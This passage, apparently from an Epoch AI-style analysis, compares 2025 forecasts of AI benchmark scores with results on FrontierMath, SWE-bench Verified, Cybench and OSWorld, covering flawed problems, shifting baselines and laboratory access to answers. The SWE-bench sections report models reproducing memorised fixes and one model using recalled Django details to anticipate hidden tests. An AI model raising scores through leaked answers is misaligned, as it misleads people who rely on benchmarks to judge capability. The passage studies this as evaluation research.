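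The survey and the 2022 tournament had different forecasters, different lengths of time to the deadline and different evidence about reasoning models, so comparing them doesn't show that people had learned from their earlier underestimates. Superforecasters surveyed in December 2024 might again have given medians that were too low. Respondents with shorter and longer timelines nearly tied, which is some evidence that the result didn't depend on choosing believers in rapid progress, but even the longer-timeline group expected a great deal from AI by most people's standards.

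People with this outlook did not always get the pace right either. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantities it had forecast was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Those quantities include computing power and company valuations as well as test scores, and the result depends on how they are weighted. A simple average over the 15 predictions, seven of which are about computing power, gives 75%. The scenario was too fast by either measure, so its wider set of predictions for 2025 was further off than the survey's benchmark medians.

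## FrontierMath: forecasts before and after OpenAI's o3

The AI 2025 survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the official result was 40.7%. The median was this close only because two groups of respondents erred in opposite directions. Those who answered before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, on 20 December 2024, forecast scores that were far too low, and those who answered afterwards forecast scores that were somewhat too high. In 2026 Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the test's problems, so it is now much less clear that the later group overestimated the pace of progress.

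### An announcement in the middle of the survey

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. Roughly a quarter of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. The survey's materials listed two models tied for the best score at 2%, after one trial each, and three others at 1%. Binksmith and colleagues also quoted Fields medalist Terence Tao, who thought that in the near term solving such problems would take an expert in the area, or someone like a graduate student working with AI and algebra software.

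Three weeks after the survey opened, o3 raised the best score to about 24%. Binksmith and colleagues marked this figure as unconfirmed because they were unsure whether o3's run had stayed within the survey's cost limit. The 24% was their best guess, interpolated from estimates of o3's costs and human costs.

Epoch AI puts the median forecast from before the o3 announcement "around 30%" below the result of 40.7%, and the median from after it around 10% too high. These differences must be in percentage points, so the medians were about 11% and 51%. If the 30% were relative, the earlier median would have been 28.5%, but Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded it.

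If the 353 people who answered the FrontierMath question split in the same proportion as those on the survey's leaderboard, about 118 (a third) answered before the o3 announcement and about 235 after it.

The overall median was 40%, so half of all respondents predicted less than that. If nearly everyone in the earlier third did, the rest of that half was a sixth of all respondents, or a quarter of the later group. About three-quarters of the later group would therefore have predicted more than 40%. The published median would have been about 11% if the survey had closed on 19 December, and about 51% if it had opened on 21 December.

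The gain ratios differ just as much. The ratio is about 0.23 for the earlier group, which started from 2%, and about 1.6 for the later group, which started from 24%. The earlier forecast was meant to cover thirteen months but failed within three weeks.

The two groups were made up of different people, so some of the 40-point difference could reflect who was in each group, but this probably doesn't explain much of it. The small Metaculus group, which forecast in February 2025 when o3's score was already known, had an even higher median of 65.7%.

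### OpenAI's measurements and Epoch AI's

OpenAI measured the 24% baseline for o3, but Epoch AI measured the 40.7% result. When Epoch AI tested o3, the highest score was about 18.7%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more powerful software around the model or more computing power. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

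The choice of problems alone could account for much of the gap. The standard error is about 3 points for a score of 25% on 180 problems and about 2 points for a score of 18.7% on 290 problems. If the two sets were independent and equally difficult, a gap of 6 points would be about 1.6 standard errors, which isn't very unusual.

Mixing the two measurements made progress in 2025 look slower than it was. The official figures give a gain of 16.7 points after o3, from 24% to 40.7%, while Epoch AI's own figures give a gain of 22 points, from 18.7% to 40.7%. The later respondents saw a score of 24% and predicted 51%, a gain of 27 points. That is 5 points more than the gain Epoch AI measured, so about half of their 10-point error came from the baseline they were given.

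On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI also increased tenfold the amount of text a model could process on each problem, because models were increasingly reaching the old limit. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% under the old limit and 29% under the new one. A few points of the year's rise may therefore have come from the higher limit, which would bring the true gain closer to the official one.

By December the two organisations' figures agreed closely. OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on 11 December, and the survey resolved at 40.7%. On 290 problems, those scores correspond to 117 and 118 correct answers.

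### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and to the solutions of 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, from Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added in July 2025. No other AI company had this access. A company could use it to train its models on the answers, or to find out which kinds of problem to train them on.

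If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds. GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from 2026, gives mixed evidence on this:

| Problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% solved | 42% solved |
| Tier 4 | 25% solved | 55% solved |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. The comparison for Tiers 1 to 3 is weak because, with only 53 held-out solutions, a gap would have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant. OpenAI could also read those 53 problems, so the comparison can't measure any benefit from knowing the questions. Tier 4 is a better test because OpenAI had neither the problems nor the solutions for the held-out part, and GPT-5.4 Pro did better on that part.

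This is some evidence that OpenAI's later scores on the test were genuine. It doesn't establish that o3's first score was, because that score came from a different model and OpenAI measured it itself. Forecasters who discounted that score a little in early 2025 had good reason to.

### Expectations during 2025

Expectations stayed high well after o3's announcement. In May 2025, the researcher who later wrote Epoch AI's analysis of the survey expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. The researcher still thinks that even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast, because models would score about that much if they could soon solve the undergraduate problems and most of the graduate-level ones.

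Looking back in early 2026, the researcher blamed two mistakes, giving too much weight to o3's sudden jump and assuming that problems in higher tiers would also be harder for AI. Models sometimes reach the right answer by an informal argument that skips the intended work. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Such a problem can be hard for a mathematician but fairly easy for a model, and the reverse also happens.

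By October the best score Epoch AI had seen in a single run was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) asked how many problems any model had ever solved, which gives an idea of how much scores could rise if models merely became more reliable. Part of the answer came from running two systems many times:

| Number of runs | Solved at least once by GPT-5 | Solved at least once by ChatGPT Agent |
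|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one point less than the previous one. If that pattern continued, GPT-5 would level off below 50%. To check this, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. GPT-5 solved none of them.

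When Epoch AI included all the other runs it had collected, the share of problems solved at least once rose to 57% (165 of 290). ChatGPT Agent was the only model to solve 14 of these, probably because it could search the web. Epoch AI estimated that unlimited further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would add at most 7 percentage points. It allowed another 6 for the other models, and so put the ceiling for AI models of the time at about 70%.

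The best score on FrontierMath rose from 29% to 40.7% in the last ten weeks of 2025, still well below the 57% of problems that at least one model had already solved. Epoch AI had projected that a model would score 70% in the first half of 2026.

Traders on Manifold also bet on FrontierMath, and the related markets listed in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* show their forecasts on 13 December 2025. They gave a 2% chance of a score over 80% that year and a 55% chance of one over 85% before 2028. A market on the top score in 2025 stood at 57.2, although OpenAI had announced a record of 40.3% two days earlier. That market's rules may have differed from the survey's, or it may have had too few traders to correct the error. If it was about the same score, its forecast was 16 points too high with less than three weeks left in the year.

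### Errors in the test itself

None of these forecasters knew how many of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% contained errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI then screened the problems with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and mathematicians reviewed what the models had flagged. Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May 2026 that the screening had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid.

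The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1-3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. These changes affect 147 of the original 350 problems.

Some of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of one public problem, which several models had been answering correctly as written. It also found a bug in the program that graded a Tier 4 problem. Five versions of OpenAI's models had solved that problem but received no credit.

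GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 when OpenAI released it, but its score on the corrected problems is 67%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. Faulty problems can explain nearly all of the difference. Epoch AI left 172 of the 300 problems in these tiers (57%) unchanged. A model that solved 67% of those and none of the others would have scored 38% on the original test, close to GPT-5.2's original score.

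Errors in the problems probably also affected the ceiling that Epoch AI estimated in October 2025. The share of problems that at least one model had solved, 57%, almost exactly matches the share that later needed no correction. This is partly coincidence, since models must have matched the official answer on some problems that Epoch AI later changed. But the grading program would probably have rejected any correct answer to many of the problems that no model had solved. GPT-5's 1,000 failed attempts at ten unsolved problems may be due as much to flaws in those problems as to the model's limits.

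The table compares the forecasts with the official result and with GPT-5.2's score on the corrected problems. The medians for the two survey groups are approximate.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Error against the official 40.7% | Difference from the corrected 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, before o3 | 11% | −30 points | −56 points |
| Survey, everyone | 40% | −1 point | −27 points |
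| Survey, after o3 | 51% | +10 points | −16 points |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 65.7% | +25 points | −1 point |

The third column is the right one for scoring the forecasts, because forecasters were asked about the test as it was then. The last column can't simply replace it as a measure of how well they judged AI progress, because o3 would also have scored higher on a sound test in December 2024, and forecasters would have started from that higher score.

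Suppose o3's score had risen from 24% to about 40%, in the same proportion as GPT-5.2's. Respondents who expected a further gain of 27 points would then have predicted 67% and been exactly right. Those who expected o3's score to roughly double would have predicted about 84% and been 17 points too high. The survey didn't show which way people reasoned, so the 10-point overprediction is poor evidence that forecasters overreacted to o3. The researcher's forecast of 75%, based on the number of problems at each level, would have been only 8 points too high. The group that answered before o3 predicted far too low a score on either version of the test.

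### Scores in 2026

Faulty problems had also lowered the scores that people used to make forecasts for 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 50% on the original test, 20 points below what Epoch AI had projected for the first half of the year. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored almost 70% on the corrected test.

AI models then made large gains on Tier 4 within months of its release in July 2025. It had 50 problems, most of them by professors and postdoctoral researchers who each turned several weeks of their own research into a question with a checkable answer. The best model at the time, o4-mini, solved 3 of the 48 private problems (6.25%). Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

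| Model | Score on the corrected Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's score means it missed one of the 41 private problems. It also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved. That problem was another of Pantone's, and this time the model's solution was fairly close to Pantone's own. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, and the best Tier 4 score it lists is now 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had forecast saturation by 2030.

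Epoch AI has moved on to problems that mathematicians haven't solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website devoted to the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so a valid proof can't be marked wrong because of a faulty answer key. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, which is about what AI models scored on FrontierMath in November 2024.

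## SWE-bench Verified: a forecast that came out too high

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the AI 2025 survey's five benchmarks on which the median forecast was clearly too high. Respondents expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 80.9%, a difference of about 35 of the test's 500 problems. The AI 2027 scenario was further off, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the best score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project later called progress on the test "surprisingly slow". Both forecasts concern the same test in the same year, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

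### How the test scores a repair

Each problem starts with an issue (a bug report or request) posted about one of twelve Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A programmer has already resolved the issue through a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers accepted. The AI gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change.

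OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests, which the AI never sees. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes before and after the fix, so it catches changes that break something else. A repair counts only if it passes every test in both sets. Most repairs are small, and Epoch AI says the benchmark mainly measures the ability to fix simple bugs in well-known projects.

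Programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests sometimes depend on details that nobody could infer from the issue. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request to show type information in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a working repair fails if it uses a different name. In a problem from the algebra library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the AI reads about only one of them.

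OpenAI tried to remove such problems when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. Some faulty problems got through, so the practical ceiling is below 100%. If the ceiling is 99%, a forecast of 88% leaves room for a model to fail 11% of the problems in addition to the faulty ones, but only 2% if the ceiling is 90%.

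### Three possible starting scores

The best score was 55% when the survey opened, and it rose to 62% during December 2024. Either could be the baseline, as could o3's 71.7%, which Binksmith and colleagues had refused to count as a best-of-five score. The table gives the gain ratio for each baseline.

| Baseline | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, when the survey opened | 33 points | 25.9 points | 1.27 |
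| 62%, later in December 2024 | 26 points | 18.9 points | 1.38 |
| 71.7%, announced for o3 | 16.3 points | 9.2 points | 1.77 |

All three ratios show overprediction. The first two are fairer if Binksmith and colleagues were right that o3's score was best-of-five. The final 80.9% had to come from single attempts, so subtracting a best-of-five score from it makes the year's progress look too small. In May 2025, the best score Binksmith and colleagues would accept was still only 70%.

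Respondents also used different baselines. The organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after it opened, and Epoch AI found that some written explanations started from 55% and others from about 72%. Someone who predicted 88% from a baseline of 72% expected a gain of 16 points. The best single-attempt score rose 19 points from its December level, so this person slightly underestimated progress, and their forecast was too high only because their baseline was too high. Someone who predicted the same score from 55% expected a gain of 33 points and overestimated progress. The published median doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

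AI 2027 started from 72%, presumably o3's score rounded up. It predicted a gain of 13 points, to 85%, and the actual gain was 2.5, for a gain ratio of 5.2. Starting from 70% lowers the ratio to 3.3, still far worse than the survey's. The scenario came out in April 2025, which left about three months for a rise that would have taken eight months at that year's average pace. Counting several attempts per problem wouldn't have made the forecast correct, since OpenAI's codex-1 reached only 83.9% with eight attempts.

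The AI Futures Project calculated that the score rose at about 19% of the pace it had predicted, compared with roughly 65% for the scenario's quantitative predictions as a whole. The project was much closer on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for OpenAI when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

### Why forecasters expected 88%

Some respondents argued that coding problems suit reasoning models. The rise to 80.9% is consistent with that, but forecasters who started from o3's score had already counted the first big gain from reasoning. Reaching 88% required another large gain from later reasoning models within the year. They improved more slowly than that, and the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

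Others pointed out that laboratories optimise their models for this test. Anthropic often lists it first when it announces a model, and some people's job is to raise the score. This was a good reason to expect progress, but a weaker reason to expect it to speed up, because laboratories were probably already doing this in 2024. Optimisation also has little effect on a problem whose tests require a function name that the problem description doesn't mention, unless the model has seen the answer.

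A third argument was that scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. Respondents who thought the best score was already 72% expected it to climb quickly to the ceiling, which they put at about 90%. On a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, the time between two scores is proportional to the change in

ln(p / (c − p))

where p is the score and c the ceiling. If c is 90%, growth is fastest at 45%, and a score of 72% is well past that point. Going from 72% to 88% then takes about 2.6 times as long as going from 55% to 72%. The S-curve was a good argument for rapid progress through the 60s and low 70s. For the last stretch it was an argument for patience, and the forecasters who used it to justify 88% within a year had it backwards.

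### Why the score stopped at 81%

Epoch AI considers all three arguments broadly right and finds it "slightly puzzling" that the score didn't end closer to 90%. It doubts that faulty problems held the score down, because separate analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10%. That would leave a ceiling of 90 to 95%, well above the actual score.

OpenAI's later audit found more faults. It took the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems:

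- About 49 had tests that insisted on a particular way of writing the repair.
- About 26 had tests for features that the issue didn't describe.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and 88% would have been impossible. But OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, the highest possible score would rise to about 90%.

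METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) has some evidence that the tests rarely reject good work. Project maintainers reviewed 31 AI repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a repair worth accepting for only one problem. This conflicts with OpenAI's result less than it seems to. METR pooled failures from several models, while OpenAI chose problems that o3 kept failing. Maintainers also apply a stricter standard than whether the code works, so they may have turned down some repairs that fixed the bug. With only 27 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the share with a wrongly rejected repair runs up to about 19%.

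Some sound problems were also hard for the models of 2025. Across all of Epoch AI's runs, the models had together solved 87% of the problems. To reach the forecast of 88%, a single model would have had to solve more problems, with one attempt at each, than all of those models combined. Epoch AI's scores are often lower than the laboratories', so 87% isn't a firm limit, but a model could have met the forecast only if it rarely failed problems it was able to solve.

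Luck in a single run can't account for much of the miss, although chance is Epoch AI's remaining explanation. If the 500 problems are treated as a random sample, a score of 80.9% has a standard error of 1.8 points. The forecast was about four standard errors too high, and repeated runs on the same problems vary by less than one.

The timing of model releases is a more plausible source of luck. If a laboratory finishes its next model in December rather than February, the year-end record can change by several points. Traders on Manifold at one point gave a 59% chance of a final score between 75% and 85%, and a 36% chance of a score above 85%. They therefore thought a result near the survey's median was quite possible.

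Faulty tests probably slowed the final gains without making a score of 88% unreachable. Scores that laboratories reported in early 2026 support this, though the models may have already seen the answers.

### Higher scores and contaminated problems

The record barely moved for the first three months of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%. On 7 April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five trials. Nine days later, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, according to the technology site Noqta (2026). That score was two problems short of the survey's median. Unlike Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 was available to the general public.

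Epoch AI measured lower scores in its independent runs, with 79% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Opus 4.7. The 83% is the highest score it lists for any model on the benchmark, so no model has reached 88% in its runs.

The jump to 93.9% surprised people who had followed the test closely. One commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had built a method for converting SWE-bench scores into time horizons, but never published it because scores seemed to level off well below 100%, and hadn't been sure that 93.9% was possible. With this method, the new score raised the estimated 50% time horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours, though such estimates are very sensitive to the assumed maximum score.

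OpenAI had already argued in February that scores on the test no longer measured progress in coding, because models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. The code and its fixes are public, so they easily end up in training data. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, with up to 15 turns to find questions that showed a model had seen the problem before. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official fix and used a separate model to check that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

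All three models reproduced details of some problems or their fixes:

- GPT-5.2 recalled the exact fix for a problem in the web framework Django from a short snippet of the issue.
- Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change, the file it belonged to and a programmer's comment, word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID to recall its description and the official fix.

This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points that added to their scores. OpenAI's best evidence of an effect on scores is a Django problem whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. While working on the repair, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Its knowledge of later Django versions therefore let it predict what the hidden tests would check.

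Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which means it solved about 470 of the 500 problems on average. OpenAI's engineers found 82 of the 500 faulty, leaving 418 others, so Mythos Preview must have solved at least 51 of the faulty ones. Either many of those problems were more solvable than the engineers thought, or the model had information about the fixes that wasn't in the issues.

Anthropic tested for memorisation by removing problems that its detectors had flagged. The main setting removed 8 to 15% of each SWE-bench test Anthropic screened, and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The full lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 would remain. Opus 4.6 scored higher on the unflagged problems than on the whole test, which means Mythos Preview would still have scored above 90% on them.

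Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, although it found signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder problems. Anthropic says its detectors are imperfect, and they might miss general knowledge of the kind GPT-5.2 used on the Django problem. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 also held after it excluded problems with signs of memorisation.

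SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with larger repairs, provides better evidence that the gain was real. OpenAI found much less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on it, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6. Memorising more of SWE-bench Verified would be unlikely to raise a model's score on SWE-bench Pro by 24 points.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It may have acted partly out of self-interest, since Anthropic's models had held the record for most of the test's history. But OpenAI had also created the test, and it published examples of the test's faults that anyone can check. Anthropic's later report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also leaves out SWE-bench Verified, though it gives results for SWE-bench Pro and two other variants.

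The replacements have similar weaknesses. OpenAI later found comparable flaws in another coding test and traced them to how open-source projects work. Programmers and maintainers settle many details in conversation, so the issue, the final code and the tests don't always match.

### Repairs that pass but that maintainers would reject

The tests can also be too lenient. METR asked four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects to review AI repairs as they would any other pull request, without telling them whether a human or an AI had written them. The sample covered 95 problems and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

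Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7.

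Some rejected repairs had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. Human contributors can normally respond to criticism, but the models had only one attempt, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they usually run.

Scores under the maintainers' standard rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had set records. If the difference is real, forecasters who extend the trend in test scores will overestimate how quickly AI repairs become usable.

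Respondents were asked about the tests, so METR's finding doesn't change the accuracy of the 88% forecast. But it limits what they could have learned from a correct forecast, because a model can pass the tests on 88% of problems and still produce acceptable repairs for far fewer.

### The level and the date

The score passed 88% on 7 April 2026, 97 days after the survey's deadline. Anyone who made the forecast in late December 2024 expected the rise to take about 12 months, but it took about 15 and a half, so progress ran at roughly 80% of the expected pace. The score also first reached 85%, the level forecast in AI 2027, on 7 April, about nine months late. AI 2027 predicted that the rise would take three months, and it took a year.

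By this measure, the survey's forecast was right about the level and moderately wrong about the date, while AI 2027's was badly wrong about the date. The measure is generous in one respect, because a single model, Mythos Preview, raised the record from 81% to 94%. If Anthropic had not published that model's results, the record in April would have been two problems short of 88%.

Many respondents who chose 88% did so because they thought scores would level off at around 90%. They expected the best model to reach that level sooner than it did, and they also set the ceiling too low. Their overprediction for 2025 therefore suggests that they underestimated how long the last 20 points would take, at least until a much stronger model appeared. It is poor evidence that they overestimated what AI would eventually score on this test.

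## Cybench, OSWorld and RE-Bench: forecasts of agent performance

The AI 2025 survey's median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, but it was 20 points too low for Cybench and almost 13 points too low for OSWorld. On RE-Bench, the median forecast of 1.1 nearly matched the result of 1.13. However, a wrong baseline may explain about half of the Cybench error, and changes to the tasks could explain most of the OSWorld error. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven problems, so the true best score could have been well above or below the forecast.

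Binksmith and colleagues gave respondents a human score for each test. The table shows the share of the gap between the baseline and that human score that the median respondent expected AI to close in 2025, and the share it actually closed.

| Benchmark | Human score | Expected share of the gap | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 100%: at least one professional team solved each challenge | 42% | 72% |
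| OSWorld | 72.4%: computer science students, one attempt per task | 74% | 100% |
| RE-Bench | 1.27: the best of eight experts' eight-hour attempts | 74% | 79% |

Respondents expected AI to close about three-quarters of the gap on both OSWorld and RE-Bench. AI closed most of the gap on Cybench too, although it was reasonable to expect less there because the human score could be 100% without any single team solving all 40 challenges.

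### Cybench

On Cybench, the AI has to work without a list of intermediate steps, and the survey allowed up to ten attempts per challenge. According to the rules on Manifold, the organisers chose this limit because human teams can usually submit several answers but not an unlimited number.

Respondents saw a baseline of 35%, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than o1's 45%. The higher score comes from tests that the US and UK AI safety institutes ran before o1's public release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The US institute gave each model ten attempts at every challenge. o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once, and the best older model solved 35%, a difference of four challenges. On single attempts, o1 averaged 35% and the older model 30%, a difference of only two challenges.

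The 45% may understate what o1 could do. The early version had trouble calling tools, and the institutes spent much less on each task than a human would have cost. They also stopped each attempt after 100 messages.

The forecast was too low whichever baseline is used. The gain ratio was 0.57 with a baseline of 35%, which gives a predicted gain of 27 points, and 0.46 with a baseline of 45%.

The second ratio is a little unfair to respondents, who would probably have made higher forecasts if they had known about the 45% baseline. If they had still expected a gain of 27 points, their median would have been 72%, which is 10 points too low. On that assumption, the wrong baseline explains half of the miss. Someone who expected the score to grow by the same factor, 62/35, would have predicted 80%, which is nearly right. But that method fails at higher scores, since a baseline of 60% would give a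 forecast of 106%.

The final score also comes from a slightly different test. The question covered Cybench's original 40 challenges, but Ajeya Cotra notes that Anthropic set up only 39, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 (82%). On all 40, the score would have been 80% if it had failed the missing challenge and 82.5% if it had solved it. The missing challenge can therefore change the error by only about two points, and the gain ratio stays between 0.45 and 0.60 whichever baseline is used.

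Comments by traders on Manifold give an idea of when the score rose. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of 39 challenges, or 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have solved 30 of 37, or 81%, with three challenges left out because of problems with the testing set-up. Nearly all of the rise above the survey's median among Anthropic's models therefore came in a single generation. A forecaster who was right about the average pace of progress could still have been 20 points off because of when that generation arrived.

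#### Would laboratories publish the scores?

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing. In these explanations, Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the low forecasts on Cybench. One was that some respondents argued that the test was very hard but didn't extend the trend in its scores. A test's difficulty doesn't imply a particular score, and AI can improve quickly on a test that is hard for humans.

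Other forecasters expected laboratories to withhold high scores. A model that does well on Cybench may also be good at real cyberattacks, so a high score could bring a laboratory unwelcome scrutiny. A forecast based on this reasoning depends on separate judgements about how capable AI will be and how much laboratories will publish.

The second judgement can lower a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster expects the best AI to score 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but thinks there is a 40% chance that nobody will publish a score above 45%. Their median for the best published score is then about 70%. If the result is 82%, the forecast looks 12 points too low, even though the forecaster misjudged the AI by only 2 points.

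There were good reasons to doubt that scores would stay secret. Cybench is public, so anyone with access to a model can run it, and the US institute had already published a score for OpenAI's newest model. Anthropic reported the winning score itself. OpenAI also showed little reluctance to raise its own cyber risk rating. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating would go from low to medium by the end of 2025, and OpenAI made that change before replacing the rating system in April.

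Within a few months, there was some evidence that reasoning models were improving quickly at these challenges. On OpenAI's set of professional capture-the-flag challenges, o1 scored 23%, o3 scored 58% and Deep Research, an AI agent that browses the web, scored 70%. Binksmith and colleagues cited these scores in May 2025 and expected o3 and Deep Research to beat o1 on Cybench by a considerable margin.

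An even earlier forecast was higher. When Manifold closed a version of the Cybench market with cash prizes on 13 February 2025, the median was between 75% and 85%, a range that contained the eventual result. But only about seven people had traded in it, and they gave a 19% chance that AI would solve all 40 challenges and a 12% chance that it would solve fewer than 20. The survey's median might suggest that they should have been more confident, and the correct range was partly luck.

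### OSWorld

A typical OSWorld task is to add page numbers to a document. The scoring script checks only the final state of the computer, so the AI can reach the goal by any route. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the AI passes them only by recognising this.

The students who provided the human score had basic software skills but hadn't seen the tasks or the particular programs before. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks, with a median time of about 2 minutes. Pass@k scores didn't count in the survey because the students had one attempt at each task and couldn't see the scoring script.

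#### Clicking and coding

Respondents disagreed about what made the tasks hard. According to Epoch AI, those with high forecasts thought the obstacles were mostly engineering problems, which researchers could solve with enough time and effort. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks required understanding images of the screen, which language models were often bad at.

The second argument was weaker than it looked, because an AI can do much of the work by writing code. Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld and sorted the tasks by how much they depend on the graphical interface, the windows and buttons a human would click. About 15% need only a terminal, where the user types commands. In another 30%, commands and short Python programs can replace much of the clicking. For example, an AI can fill each blank cell of a spreadsheet with the value above it by finding the file and changing it with a few lines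 of code.

Agents that could run code scored considerably higher than those that could only click and type. One of them, CoAct-1, had reached 60.76% by the summer of 2025, just above the survey's median forecast for December. Forecasters who expected low scores were right that AI was bad at using screens in 2024, but they overestimated how much this would hold scores down. Epoch AI thinks that when people made their forecasts, few knew that agents could run code instead, so the mistake was understandable.

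Coding ability doesn't fully explain the later progress. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, in a category for models without a separate channel for running code. Such models can still type commands into an on-screen terminal. But only about 45% of the tasks can be done in large part with code, so the model must also have completed many of the others.

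#### A test that changed during the year

In July 2025, XLANG Lab, which runs OSWorld, released a revised version of the test. The lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of roughly ten people spent about two months dealing with more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had started to block automated visitors. Others had changed their layout, so the scoring scripts no longer recognised a correct answer. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some scripts rejected valid solutions that the team hadn't thought of.

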